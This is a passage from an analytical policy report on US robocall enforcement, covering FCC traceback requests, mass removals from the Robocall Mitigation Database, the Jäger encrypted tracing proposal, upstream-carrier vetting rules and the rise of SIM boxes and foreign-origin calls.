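The FCC regularly invites applications to run the traceback process, but no organization besides the Industry Traceback Group applied in 2025, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025). The arrangement is slightly awkward because a trade association of phone companies runs a process that can lead to the removal of its members' competitors. However, the group only supplies the evidence, and the FCC decides whether to remove a company.

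### What it costs to ignore a request

The mildest consequence for carriers that refuse to take part in tracebacks is publicity: the FCC's annual report to Congress must list them and any reasons they gave, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026). This will do little to deter a company that can start again under another name. The serious penalty is removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database, after which other US carriers must refuse the company's calls.

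SK Teleco was the first carrier to be shut down over the 24-hour rule, according to the group. The group had identified SK Teleco as the originating carrier for recorded calls in which "Mary" or "Kimberly" from Walmart told people that someone had ordered a $919.45 PlayStation on their account. Between March 31 and April 11, 2025, SK Teleco failed to answer 16 traceback requests.

The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) describes what happened next. When the FCC sent a formal notice in December 2025, SK Teleco blamed its spam filter and said it had completed the 16 answers or was working on them. The group still had none of them in March 2026. In April the FCC sent another order by certified mail. SK Teleco signed for it but did not answer. The FCC removed the company on June 12, 2026, about 14 months after the missed requests.

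The next cases took longer:

- February 27, 2024: Advantage Investors receives the first of 12 requests that it will ignore.
- July 15, 2025: Summit Industries and Globe Tech Solutions receive the last requests on the FCC's list.
- August 2025: The state attorneys general's Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force (2025) writes to Advantage Investors, setting out the duty to answer within 24 hours.
- September 29, 2025: The FCC emails nine carriers and gives them 14 days to answer their old requests.
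- August 27, 2026: None has complied, so the FCC issues a formal order with another 14-day deadline.
- November 13, 2026: The FCC removes eight of the nine. Other carriers have two days to stop accepting their calls, according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*.

The ninth company, Collection 3, was not among those removed. Advantage Investors was removed more than two years and eight months after the first request it ignored. The FCC's email to the company demanded an answer within two weeks, but the FCC issued its order eleven months later. The rules set a strict deadline for carriers, but the regulator takes more than a year to act when one misses it.

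Nine removals are also few given that 77 carriers ignored at least three requests each in 2024 alone. In an average month of 2025, the group also came across 30 or more carriers it hadn't seen before, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*.

Three of the eight (Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream) joined the database on the same day in April 2024 and have consecutive registration numbers. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that send traffic, vanish when detected and reappear under new names. Consecutive registrations are what one would expect from such a network, though they may only mean that one agent filed the paperwork for all three.

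### How much the group traces

The group's letter to the FCC gives these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | From the portal's launch to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 | 17,030 |
| Traces of targeted live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 | not given |
| Carriers identified | 699 | 714 | 2,158 |
| Carriers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 | 459 |
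| Average number of hops per trace | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Completed traces in which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% | 73% (since late 2021) |
| Subpoenas and similar demands received | 198 | 330 | 802 |

The letter gives no completion rate. The 69% covers only completed traces, so it leaves out those that stopped because a carrier did not respond. It also counts warnings together with disconnections, and a caller who gets a warning can keep calling.

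The group has opened more traces per month since then. By 2026 it reported that it had initiated about 40,000 traces and answered more than 1,100 subpoenas. In the FCC's August 2026 order, a trace request from early December 2024 has the number 21378, and one from July 10, 2025 has the number 29363. If the portal numbers traces in sequence, the group opened about 8,000 in a little over seven months, or about 1,100 a month. The same method gives about 470 a month for most of 2024, when the group reported an average of 418, so it seems to overestimate slightly.

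Even 1,100 traces a month is tiny next to the number of illegal calls, though nobody knows that number well. Adei and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of millions a year, while Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* refers to billions a month. At 300 million a year, the group would be tracing about one illegal call in 23,000; at two billion a month, it would be tracing one in 1.8 million. RRAPTOR, the commercial honeypot, received an average of 6,682 calls a day in early 2024, more than the group traced in that entire year.

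Tracing a small sample of robocalls can still be enough. If a firm plays one recording to a million people, tracing any one of those calls leads to the firm. The group makes this argument when it says its traces represent "millions or billions" of calls. Sampling works less well for live scams, in which a fraudster may research one victim and call once. The group more than doubled its traces of such calls in 2024, but each trace represents far fewer calls.

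The sample is also not random. About 800 of the 2024 traces came from law enforcement referrals, and the group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes because it chose to look for them. A change in the mix of traced calls may therefore reflect a change in what the group looked for.

### Project Point of No Entry

The best evidence on what happens after a trace comes from the FTC's Project Point of No Entry, which targeted gateway carriers. The FTC published 31 enforcement actions, each with a table of traced calls and links to recordings. Prasad and colleagues collected 1,353 of these recordings, from December 2020 to October 2023, and compared them with the calls their honeypot, the Robocall Observatory, had received.

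The researchers grouped calls into campaigns, which are sets of calls that play the same or nearly the same recording. Of the 360,723 Observatory calls in campaigns, 19,735 (5.5%) belonged to a campaign that the FTC had acted against. The paper's summary describes this as 5.5% of all robocalls in the study, which is too broad because the Observatory recorded only some of its calls, and many of those were silent or matched no other call. Still, the 31 actions reached one in 18 of the calls that the researchers could classify, which is a large share for so few actions.

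The FTC's actions came late. Of 101 campaigns in the FTC's tables that also called the Observatory, 96 had called it before their first traced call in the tables, by an average of 387 days. This suggests that honeypots could have supplied samples much sooner. The average doesn't measure how long investigators took to notice a campaign, because the tables contain only a small fraction of all traces and the group may have traced the same recording earlier. It also leaves out the other five campaigns and the time between the first traced call and the FTC's action.

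#### Did 99% of the campaigns stop?

Prasad and colleagues write that about 99% of the campaigns ceased after the enforcement actions. They don't show the calculation, and their counts allow several:

- Of the 1,621 campaigns that the Observatory heard in 2024, eight matched an FTC case, or 0.5%. For RRAPTOR it was 94 of 15,084, or 0.6%. Subtracting either from 100% gives roughly 99%, but that is the share of 2024's campaigns that the FTC had never targeted. It says nothing about how many of the FTC's targets stopped.
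- In total, 1,925 Observatory campaigns matched an FTC case. If eight of them were still active in 2024, 99.6% had stopped. This is at least the right kind of fraction.
- Those 1,925 correspond to only 101 distinct campaigns in the FTC's data, or about 19 matches each. The eight survivors could all be versions of one FTC campaign, in which case 99% of the 101 stopped. If they belong to eight different ones, the figure is 92%.

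The larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. Robocall recordings are short-lived, so campaigns that would have ended anyway count as successes for the FTC. More than half of the callback numbers the Observatory extracted from recordings were in use for less than a day.

The paper's counts allow a rough check of how many campaigns stopped without enforcement. The Observatory recorded 43,822 campaigns over five years. Excluding the 1,925 that matched an FTC case leaves 41,897, of which 1,613 were active in 2024. So about 96% of the campaigns outside the FTC's project were also inactive that year. The figure for older campaigns must be higher, because some of the 1,613 will have started in 2024. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the researchers may have grouped the 2024 calls separately, which would make the two totals hard to compare. But a 99% stopping rate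 is much less impressive if the rate without enforcement was 96% or more.

The business behind a campaign can also continue after the campaign ends. If a robocaller records a new script, that counts as one campaign stopped and another begun. Some campaigns continued with the same script, and most of these were still impersonating Amazon. One campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, had spread its calls over ten carriers, so action against any one of them left nine others.

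The FTC study can't separate the effect of enforcement from ordinary turnover, but enforcement through carriers may still work. Rupy cites a case in which the FCC told all US carriers to act against the car-warranty calls of 2022, and the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours. Ordinary turnover could hardly produce such a sudden drop.

### Jäger: tracing without asking each carrier

Adei and colleagues, who include two of the honeypot researchers, took a few hundred traces a month as their starting point and designed Jäger, a system meant to trace a call in seconds. Carriers would submit encrypted routing records in advance, so an investigator could look up a call without waiting for anyone to reply.

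For each call, a carrier takes the billing record that shows which carrier handed it the call and where the call went next. It then combines the calling number, the called number and the time into a scrambled label. A central authority that holds a secret key helps create the label without learning which call it is for. The carrier encrypts the record under that label and sends it to a shared store.

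The encryption is unusual because the key to each record is the authority's digital signature on that call's label. An investigator therefore needs both the details of a specific call and the authority's approval. Someone who steals all the records has neither, and the authority can limit how many lookups each investigator makes.

Carriers also sign their submissions with a method that proves a member of the group signed without revealing which one. If a record turns out to be false, a designated manager can identify the carrier that submitted it.

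The system can work without every carrier joining. If carriers 1 and 2 on the car-warranty route stay out, carrier 3's record still names carrier 2, so the investigator can start with carrier 2 and skip three requests. If carrier 1 takes part, its record alone identifies the origin. A carrier that lies will probably contradict its neighbors' records, which gives investigators evidence against it.

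Adei and colleagues built a working prototype of Jäger and released the code. They report modest computing, storage and bandwidth costs that grow in proportion to the number of calls, so a small carrier would pay little. The phone network would not have to change. Like manual tracing, Jäger can't show whether a call was illegal.

#### The objection to central records

A simpler design would have every carrier send its unencrypted records to one database. This would be fast but dangerous, because records of who called whom can reveal that someone is consulting a divorce lawyer or talking to a journalist, even without a recording of the call. Adei and colleagues expect such a database to attract intelligence agencies and police dragnets, and carriers to refuse to expose their business partners and call volumes. I find this objection to an unencrypted database convincing, particularly since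 one breach would expose everybody at once.

It is weaker against Jäger, though some of it remains. Phone numbers and call times are not very secret, so someone who suspects that two people spoke on a certain evening could try likely times until a record turned up. Preventing this depends heavily on the authority refusing such requests. The designers say that no single compromised party can break the system's protections, but they claim resistance to several dishonest parties working together only "in many cases".

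The objection would be even stronger for AI services, because a prompt log contains what people asked, while a call record shows only that they called.

The Industry Traceback Group still uses its older method of asking carriers one at a time, according to its 2026 presentation. In it, the group advertises traceback as "a post office, not a database" and says nothing is centralized. Call records do stay with the carriers, but trace results accumulate in the group's portal.

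Jäger would let investigators trace far more calls, which would help most with live scams, where a small sample misses so much. It would do little to shorten the delay between tracing calls and acting against carriers. The FCC took more than a year to cut off carriers it already knew had ignored the Industry Traceback Group.

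## The Robocall Mitigation Database: blocking and removing carriers

Tracing a scam call identifies the carrier that let it into the phone network, but other carriers still have to refuse that carrier's future calls. For decades, the FCC treated delivering calls as a carrier's basic duty and, with few exceptions, forbade carriers to block them. Since 2017 it has gradually reversed this policy, first allowing carriers to block certain calls and later requiring them to.

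### How blocking became a duty

The easiest calls to block are those showing a number that no call should come from. The area code may not exist, the number may belong to a batch that no carrier has given to a customer, or it may be a genuine number used only for incoming calls. Carriers have been allowed to block all of these calls since 2017 and required to do so since December 2025. Blocking them does almost no harm to innocent callers, because hardly anyone has a good reason to show such a number.

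Software flags calls as suspicious based on patterns, such as thousands of very short calls from one number, and on the call's signature. In 2019 the FCC let terminating carriers block these calls by default, as long as customers could opt out. Carriers are still not required to block them. A burst of school-closure calls can look a lot like a scam campaign, so requiring carriers to block every flagged call would stop many lawful ones.

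The FCC can also send a carrier a formal notice describing suspected illegal calls. The carrier must investigate and then block those calls and similar ones. If it doesn't, the FCC can order every carrier directly downstream to block all traffic from that carrier.

Carriers' broadest duty is to refuse all calls, even legitimate ones, that come directly from a carrier the FCC has removed from the Robocall Mitigation Database.

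Carriers that block calls will sometimes block lawful ones by mistake. FCC rules protect a terminating carrier from liability for these mistakes under the Communications Act and the FCC's own rules if it used reasonable analytics, applied them without favoring its own business, and let customers opt out. The protection doesn't cover other claims, so a blocked company could still try to sue over a contract.

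Carriers must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centers and government emergency numbers. According to the FCC's summary of the general blocking rules, a carrier may block a call to 911 only if it knows "without a doubt" that the call is unlawful. The rules on removed carriers don't allow 911 calls to be blocked even then.

If a carrier blocks calls by mistake, the caller can complain to the terminating carrier, which must publish a contact point for complaints on its website, handle them for free, and promptly stop blocking if the complaint is justified. But a lawful business whose own carrier has been removed from the database can't use this remedy, because blocking its calls is then correct. It has to find a new carrier, and the old one doesn't yet have to warn it.

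### A license to connect

The FCC opened the database in April 2021 as a public record of which carriers signed their calls and what the others were doing about robocalls in the meantime. The database has force because other carriers may not accept calls directly from an unlisted one. An entry is the closest thing to a license for many internet-calling companies, which probably hold no other FCC license or authorization, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July.

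The rule works because a carrier can't reach American phones without another carrier's help. A register of AI companies would need a similar way to shut out unlisted companies, such as requiring cloud companies to refuse them as customers.

To get into the database, a carrier fills in an online form. It gives its address and its role in the call path, names at least one person in charge, and reports whether it signs calls and whether it has faced recent enforcement over robocalls. It also uploads a plan describing how it vets its customers and the carriers that send it traffic, and which analytics it uses. An officer signs the filing under penalty of perjury. The carrier must correct the filing within ten business days of any change and recertify it by March 1 each year. The FCC has approved a $100 annual fee but had not begun to charge it as of July 2026.

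The filing requirements are easy to meet. The FCC has never required a plan to contain any specific measures, and it has often discovered worthless plans only after publishing them. One carrier uploaded a tax document instead of a plan. Another, Chase Tech, filed the personal details of someone unconnected to the company. FCC staff use software to check the plans, and the agency suspects that some carriers deliberately upload files that software can't read.

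Many entries also seem to be wrong about whether the carrier signs its calls. In July 2026, 6,689 filings reported full or partial use of STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 carriers had authorization to sign calls. The FCC allows a carrier to report that it signs calls only if it has obtained its own authorization. Related companies may be sharing an authorization, and the FCC asks whether they are. If they are not, about two-thirds of these filings are false or out of date.

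### The removals of 2024 to 2026

The FCC normally removes a carrier in three steps. It notifies the carrier of the problem, then issues an order giving it 14 days to fix the filing or explain itself, and finally issues a removal order. For willful violations it can skip the middle step and allow ten days. The largest removals took much longer than these deadlines suggest:

- February 26, 2024: Carriers must by now have added new information to their filings, including an updated plan.
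- March 29, 2024: The FCC emails those that missed the deadline and gives them another month.
- December 10, 2024: It orders 2,411 carriers to fix their filings or explain why they should stay.
- August 6, 2025: It removes 185 of them in the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2025).
- August 25, 2025: It removes 1,203 more in a second order, the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2025). Other carriers have two business days to stop accepting their calls.
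- March 24, 2026: It warns 35 carriers that it had let back in. This order is the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026).
- September 2, 2026: It removes 14 carriers and gives others two days to block them, as the FCC (2026) announced.

All 14 carriers were among the 35, and all 35 were among the 1,203. After the August 25 removals, many carriers asked the FCC to let them return. To avoid disrupting people's phone service, the FCC provisionally readmitted some that had at least tried to correct their filings. It then emailed each of the 35 about what was still missing. None of them replied, although all had written to the FCC to ask for readmission. The FCC removed 14 carriers twice over the same missing information, the second time two and a half years after the original deadline.

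In its two August orders, the FCC removed 1,388 carriers, roughly one for every eight of the 10,872 filings in the database in April 2026. By July the database was growing again, with more than 11,000 filings.

The August 25 list included companies as different as a utility board in Tullahoma, Tennessee, several small cable-television companies and Optus, one of Australia's largest phone companies. Some listed businesses may not be carriers at all. FCC staff have noticed that some companies that consider themselves ordinary customers file anyway, out of caution or because their phone supplier insists. Removing such a company would not reduce robocalls.

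### Removed for paperwork or for illegal calls

When the FCC (2025) announced the first 185 removals, it described the carriers as "apparently participating in illegal robocall campaigns" or obstructing investigations. However, the legal basis for the removals was incomplete filings. The FCC's order notes that the companies had transmitted suspected illegal robocalls, but describes this as "not a basis for the removal".

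The FCC seems to have chosen which carriers to remove first based on their links to illegal calls. All 185 had appeared in at least one traceback, either as the originating or gateway carrier or because they had not responded to the traceback request (FCC, 2025). The agency could then remove them for deficient paperwork, which is easier to prove than that a carrier knowingly or negligently let illegal calls through. A missing plan is obvious, while proving the latter takes an investigation.

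In its order, the FCC accused the earlier 185 providers of transmitting suspected illegal calls, but not the 1,203. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the 1,203 had transmitted such calls too.

The FCC gives over 1,400 as the number of filings it removed between January 2025 and July 2026. Adding the removals it cites to those of September and November 2026 gives this breakdown:

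| Date | Carriers removed | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2025 | 185 | Incomplete filings |
| August 25, 2025 | 1,203 | Incomplete filings |
| 2025 | 2 (Ananya Traders, Chase Tech) | No plan; a stranger's personal details |
| 2025 | 12 | Unanswered traceback requests |
| March 2026 | 1 (Belthrough) | No answer to a notice of suspected illegal traffic |
| June 2026 | 1 (SK Teleco) | No adequate answer about 16 traced calls |
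| September 2026 | 14 | Incomplete filings, for the second time |
| November 2026 | 8 | Unanswered traceback requests |

Of these 1,426 removals, 1,404 were for incomplete or false filings and 22 (about 1.5%) were for failing to answer questions about suspected illegal calls. Carrying illegal calls was never the sole stated reason for removal.

Removing carriers for paperwork failures still has some value, because a company that ignores an email and a formal order about its filing probably won't answer a traceback request within a day either. But the figure of 1,400 is a poor measure of how many illegal calls the FCC prevented.

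### Why other carriers kept taking SK Teleco's calls

SK Teleco, the source of the fake Walmart calls about a PlayStation, stayed connected for 14 months after it began ignoring traceback requests. Other carriers could have cut it off much sooner. A trace reaches the originating carrier only after the carrier that accepted its calls has named it as the source, so the companies taking SK Teleco's calls had repeated warnings. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that these companies "continued to allow" the scam calls through their networks.

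The carriers that accepted SK Teleco's calls arguably had a duty to act. Under the know-your-upstream-provider rule, a carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the carriers sending it calls are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic, but the FCC lets each carrier choose the steps. Sixteen traced calls do not prove a high volume, even if each represents thousands of others, so a carrier that wanted to keep SK Teleco's business had an excuse not to act.

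SK Teleco never disputed that it had originated the calls, and it offered no proof that the people called had consented to them. Even so, when the FCC (2026) finally ordered the carriers directly downstream to block SK Teleco, it gave them up to 30 days to begin. By contrast, the carriers removed from the database in September over incomplete filings lost their connections within two days.

The main reason for this patience is money. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". An intermediate carrier that charges for each call it passes on has the same incentive. If it refuses a customer like SK Teleco, it loses the revenue, and a competitor may carry the calls anyway.

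In ZipDX's sample, 25 carriers, about 0.2% of those in the database, accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. If the sample is typical, ignorance of who carries the illegal traffic is a poor excuse, and removing a few dozen well-chosen carriers would stop far more illegal calls than removing 1,388 with incomplete forms.

However, this comes from the sample of one company, ZipDX, which has been urging the FCC to adopt stricter rules. A carrier may also rank high because it sells service to many resellers, only a few of which are crooked. Turnover is a larger problem. The Industry Traceback Group encounters dozens of unfamiliar carriers every month, so the worst 25 may change from year to year. Removing them would help only as long as their owners stayed out of the business.

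### The same people under new names

A removed carrier can't file again unless two FCC bureaus agree. But its owner can form another company, and the database has had no reliable way to connect the new company to the old one. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three had different names but shared staff, internet addresses and customers, and continued to route illegal calls.

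An owner can even prepare the next company in advance. The FCC is investigating "dummy filings", which are entries for carriers that don't really exist. A carrier that loses its own entry could quickly resume business under one of these names. The FCC suspects that nobody keeps these entries up to date. If so, the mass removals for outdated paperwork may also have eliminated some dummy filings.

The Industry Traceback Group told the FCC in January 2026 that it had found groups of carriers that appeared to be the same business, and that a few carriers had kept signing calls after losing their certificates. When the owner of a removed carrier returns with a new company, the sales staff at the next carrier in the call path are often best placed to notice, because they see the new company's bank details and talk to its manager.

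### Knowing the customer and the carrier upstream

An originating carrier must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls. In April 2026, the FCC asked questions about this duty, including how carriers should verify, recheck and store customers' identification.

The FCC went further in its May 2026 proposal on upstream carriers, mainly because there are fewer of them. The United States has about 471 million retail phone connections but only some 11,000 carriers in the database, and each carrier takes traffic directly from a small share of those. The FCC drew on industry codes of conduct and past enforcement, including its settlement with Lingo, the carrier in the New Hampshire case. A carrier would have to do the following before signing or renewing an agreement with another carrier, and again whenever it learned something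 worrying:

1. Collect information. This includes the company's legal name, a real business address, bank and payment details, and formation records. The upstream carrier would identify everyone who owns 10% or more, supply copies of its leaders' government-issued identification, and disclose investigations from the past five years. It would also have to say whether another carrier had refused or dropped it.
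2. Review compliance. The carrier would check that the company is in the database, has authorization to sign calls if it reports signing them, and does not appear on national-security lists. It would also look for past FCC enforcement.
3. Verify the answers. Someone would have to speak to an owner or manager, confirm that the phone numbers and email addresses work, and find out whether the address is just a mailbox. Other warning signs include a recently created website, stock or AI-generated photos of staff, payment in cryptocurrency, and details that match those of a carrier already cut off.
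4. Monitor the traffic. The carrier would use analytics to look for illegal calls, and would regularly check whether the company had lost its database entry or its right to sign.
5. Act. It would have to refuse or drop a company if the evidence gave it no reasonable basis for believing that the business was real, or showed that it was probably sending illegal calls.

The FCC would also delete "high volume" from the existing rule, so a carrier could no longer argue that sixteen calls were too few to matter. It asks whether carriers should have at most 30 days to evaluate new evidence and act. Under that limit, the carriers taking SK Teleco's traffic would have had to decide by about the end of April 2025, but the actual deadline for blocking was in July 2026. ZipDX wants carriers to cut off a company within 72 hours if it can't resolve a problem they have raised.

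The proposal would also set a base penalty of $2,500 per call for failing to follow these requirements. At wholesale rates below one cent a minute, that equals the revenue from more than 250,000 minutes of calls. The penalty is a strong deterrent for a carrier with assets to lose, but a weaker one for a shell company, because the government collects so few robocall fines.

A carrier that dropped another carrier for objectively reasonable causes would be protected from liability under the Communications Act and FCC rules. The FCC asks whether it should extend that protection further and whether it legally could.

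Determined carriers would still try to evade these checks. They might mix illegal calls with lawful ones, send them in short bursts, or set up layers of shell companies so that the carrier making the checks sees only a clean one. The FCC raises all three possibilities without settling on an answer. It asks, for instance, whether a carrier should have to drop a company once a fixed percentage of that company's calls look illegal. A published threshold would be easy to enforce, but companies could easily keep their share of suspicious calls just below it.

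### The July proposals for the database

Two months later the FCC proposed changes to the database itself. The simplest, and perhaps the most useful, would let staff hold back or reject a suspicious filing before publishing it. Other carriers couldn't accept the company's calls in the meantime. The FCC also suggested quicker ways to find filings that share an address, phone number or manager with a carrier it has removed. It would also look for plans nearly identical to those of unrelated carriers.

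It also asks whether carriers should have to provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the carrier doesn't. The bank would vet the applicant, the government could collect unpaid fines from the bank, and an owner who came back under a new name would need a new letter each time. Few of the other proposals address both unpaid fines and re-entry. The FCC has not chosen an amount, and it asks whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years.

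Other proposals would make removal faster and broaden the grounds for it:

- The FCC would list the grounds for removal in its rules, including repeated appearance in tracebacks and knowingly or negligently enabling illegal calls.
- The two-step process would become standard for everything except minor defects in a filing, and the carrier would have five days to respond instead of ten.
- For the worst conduct, the FCC asks whether it could remove a carrier without first giving it a chance to respond. It also asks about suspending carriers during an investigation.
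- Carriers would need "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, because the FCC thinks the present standard of "reasonable steps" lets some "skate by".
- Removed carriers would have to warn their customers.

The FCC is also reconsidering whether to punish carriers that "knew or should have known" that calls were illegal. It rejected this test in 2023 as unrealistic and likely to disrupt the market. The test would have suited SK Teleco's downstream carriers well, since they had learned from the traces where the calls came from.

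State officials have supported this effort. After the first removals in August 2025, a group of 51 attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 carriers, including seven that the FCC had just removed from the database. In November 2026, 49 attorneys general suggested ways for the FCC to strengthen the database, Law360 reported.

### Burdens on small carriers and on privacy

The FCC expects the upstream checks to cost honest carriers little because most already do much of this work. It also asks whether small carriers would struggle, and they have some reason to worry. A three-person company whose staff work from home may have no office that counts as a real place of business, and a letter of credit could tie up money that a new company needs. The FCC would let carriers hire outside firms to make the checks, which should spread some of the cost. It also asks whether voluntary best practices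 would work instead, but these would do little to stop carriers that profit from ignoring illegal calls.

The more serious problem for small carriers is the power the rules would give larger ones. A wholesale carrier often competes for the same business customers as the small carriers whose calls it delivers, and it could drop a rival by citing suspicious traffic. The FCC proposes the "objectively reasonable" standard partly to prevent this, and would require a written explanation and five business days' notice. But it believes carriers can settle such disputes themselves. A small carrier disconnected after five days might have no customers left by the time it won the dispute. Van Loo warned about this kind of unaccountable authority, and an independent appeal decided within days would be a fairly cheap remedy.

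The privacy risk comes from many companies holding copies of the same sensitive data. A carrier that sends calls through six others would give each of them its leaders' identity documents and its bank details, and each would keep them for at least four years. Some of those carriers would be the careless or dishonest companies that the rules are meant to expose. The FCC acknowledges that collecting such data could create new risks and asks what safeguards to require. It would keep managers' contact details out of the public database. The FCC also mentions a single clearinghouse, which would reduce the number of copies but would be a very attractive target for thieves because it would hold all the data in one place.

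These concerns are manageable for the owners of 11,000 companies that chose to run phone networks. They would be much greater if the FCC checked ordinary phone customers in as much detail, which is a good reason to treat the two groups differently.

The upstream rules can't bind carriers before the second half of 2027. They were still proposals in late July 2026, and under the FCC's proposed timetable they would take effect no earlier than 12 months after official publication of a final order. Carriers would then have six months to review the companies already sending them calls. Until the rules take effect, carriers choose their own way of checking the companies upstream, as they did when SK Teleco was sending them calls.

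## Calls from abroad, and whether illegal calls fell

Suppose the dialing firm with the car-warranty pitch moves abroad and opens an account with a carrier there. It still calls the phone in Ohio and shows an American number. The foreign carrier passes the call to a second foreign carrier, which passes it to a gateway carrier, the first US-based company on the route. The gateway carrier then sends it on like any other call.

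American controls have little effect on the foreign part of this route. The FCC cannot easily make a company in another country answer questions or pay a penalty, and the local police may care little about a firm whose victims all live elsewhere.

Calls from abroad also often arrive without a signature. The North American Numbering Council, which advises the FCC, reviewed foreign practice in *Adoption of Caller ID Authentication Technology and Other Techniques to Combat Robocalls*. As of early 2022, Canada had broadly adopted STIR/SHAKEN for internet calls and France had chosen it, but most of the other countries in the review relied on different rules. A foreign signature is useful only if the two countries' governance authorities have agreed to trust each other's certificates, and even then the council expected carriers on international routes to drop many signatures at first. China has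 since introduced its own national standard, which took effect in November 2024, according to *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the communications company Infobip.

Tracing has a similar problem, because it needs an answer from every carrier on the route. Commsrisk's *This Jurisdiction Issue Makes International Traceback Useless* points out that an agreement between the United States and Britain does not bind a carrier that handled the call in a third country. Callers could pick routes through countries that refuse to share data. Commsrisk is scathing about American telecom policy in general, and the article gives no count of failed traces, but the legal point seems right. The article suggests that the first and last carriers exchange data directly, bypassing those in the middle. This would work only if the caller's own carrier were honest and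 its government cooperative.

A completed trace may not help much either. Commsrisk notes that everybody already knows about the enormous scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. The hard part is finding someone there with the power and motivation to close them.

### What a gateway carrier must do

Since the FCC cannot reach the foreign carriers, it regulates the company that lets their calls in. The gateway carrier's main duties under FCC rules are these:

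- **Sign.** It must sign internet calls that arrive unsigned and show a US number. It usually doesn't know the caller, so the honest grade is normally a C.
- **Check the sender.** The know-your-upstream-provider rule covers foreign carriers as well as domestic ones. The gateway carrier must describe its checks in its Robocall Mitigation Database filing.
- **Answer tracebacks.** It has 24 hours to name the foreign company that handed it the call.
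- **Block.** It must block numbers that should never place calls, and calls that match a formal FCC notice. It must also refuse calls showing US numbers if they come directly from a foreign carrier that is not in the database.

The last duty gives the FCC some power over companies outside its jurisdiction. A foreign carrier that wants to deliver calls with American numbers has to register, and the FCC can remove it from the register. An unregistered carrier could still send its calls through a registered one, so the gateway carrier also has to ask whose traffic it is accepting.

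Vetting customers is harder across a border. An American carrier can look up a Delaware company's formation papers in minutes, but it may not know what genuine papers look like in a country where it has never done business. Gateway carriers are still the nearest companies that American agencies can threaten, and the FTC aimed its Project Point of No Entry at them.

The controls on foreign calls depend on an American carrier having to accept each call. Foreign AI services have no equivalent checkpoint. Someone abroad can write scam emails with a model on a foreign server without using an American AI company at any stage, and the emails look like any others when they arrive.

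### Fewer foreign calls, or better disguised ones?

In 2020, about 50% of the Industry Traceback Group's traces ended with a foreign origin. In 2025, fewer than 10% did, according to TransNexus's summary of the group's presentation to FCC staff.

The gateway duties came into force between those years, but this change may not show that they worked. The figures describe the company at the end of the trace rather than the location of the caller. They also depend on carriers' own statements about which country they are in, including their database filings. A robocaller abroad can therefore make its calls count as domestic by opening an account with a US carrier or registering a carrier in Wyoming.

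Some callers abroad were already using US-based carriers in 2021. The NANC review includes figures from the Industry Traceback Group for October 2021 to February 2022. Callers abroad made almost 56% of the suspected illegal robocalls that the group traced, yet almost 60% of the traces led to a US-based originating carrier. Those shares add up to about 116%, so at least about 16% of the traced calls must have come from a caller abroad who used a US-based carrier, and the true share could be much higher. The council added that some of the "US-based" carriers had little or no physical presence, operations or management in the country.

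The group's 2025 observations fit this pattern. Most of the unfamiliar carriers it encountered had declared themselves American. It also found database filings that used the stolen identities of real companies.

A rough calculation gives another reason to doubt that the foreign calls simply stopped. If foreign calls fell from half of all illegal calls to a tenth while the number of domestic calls held steady, the total would have dropped by about 44%. But the consumer group PIRG's estimate of scam and telemarketing calls was higher in 2025 than in 2020. Without any relocation, domestic calls would have had to grow by at least 80% in those five years. The traces are not a random sample of illegal calls, so these numbers are only indicative, but relocation is a much simpler explanation than that much domestic growth.

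#### SIM boxes

A foreign caller can also avoid the gateway carrier by using a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards. The caller sends the call over the internet to a box in, say, a New Jersey apartment, and the box dials a number in Ohio as an ordinary cell phone would. The call shows a real American mobile number, and the mobile company may well give it an A because it assigned the number itself. None of the gateway duties apply, because the call enters the phone network inside the United States.

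Commsrisk reports that criminals increasingly fill these boxes with prepaid SIM cards from US companies, and that the Industry Traceback Group traced a growing number of scam calls to US mobile operators. The FCC then stopped publishing the quarterly reports that gave the number. Commsrisk speculates that the FCC stopped because the numbers were embarrassing. Without the reports, the trend is harder to check.

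Some of the fall in the foreign share comes from the group's decision to look for SIM boxes, which accounted for about 800 of its roughly 5,000 traces in 2024. If half of the other 4,200 traces had ended abroad, adding the 800 would have lowered the foreign share only from 50% to 42%. The search for SIM boxes therefore can't by itself explain a share below 10%, unless they accounted for a large majority of the group's traces in 2025.

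Relocation still has a drawback for the caller, because American police can seize the SIM box. In 2025 the US Secret Service seized 300 boxes and 300,000 SIM cards in New York, but by the end of the year Commsrisk had seen no reports of arrests. Police in Latvia seized 1,200 boxes, with cards from almost 80 countries. Britain has made it a crime to possess or supply a SIM box without a legitimate reason.

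A US shell company also leaves a bank account and formation papers, but these are of little use if the owner stole someone's identity.

The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate on June 1, 2026, may eventually give Congress better numbers. It would require a taskforce to be set up within 270 days of the bill becoming law. The taskforce would compare the number of illegal robocalls from inside and outside the country and identify the main countries that the foreign calls come from. It would not itself place new duties on carriers.

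### The bar on three Chinese carriers

A foreign caller can also look American by holding American numbers. An internet-calling company with "direct access" gets them from the body that administers US numbers, while other companies have to get them from another carrier.

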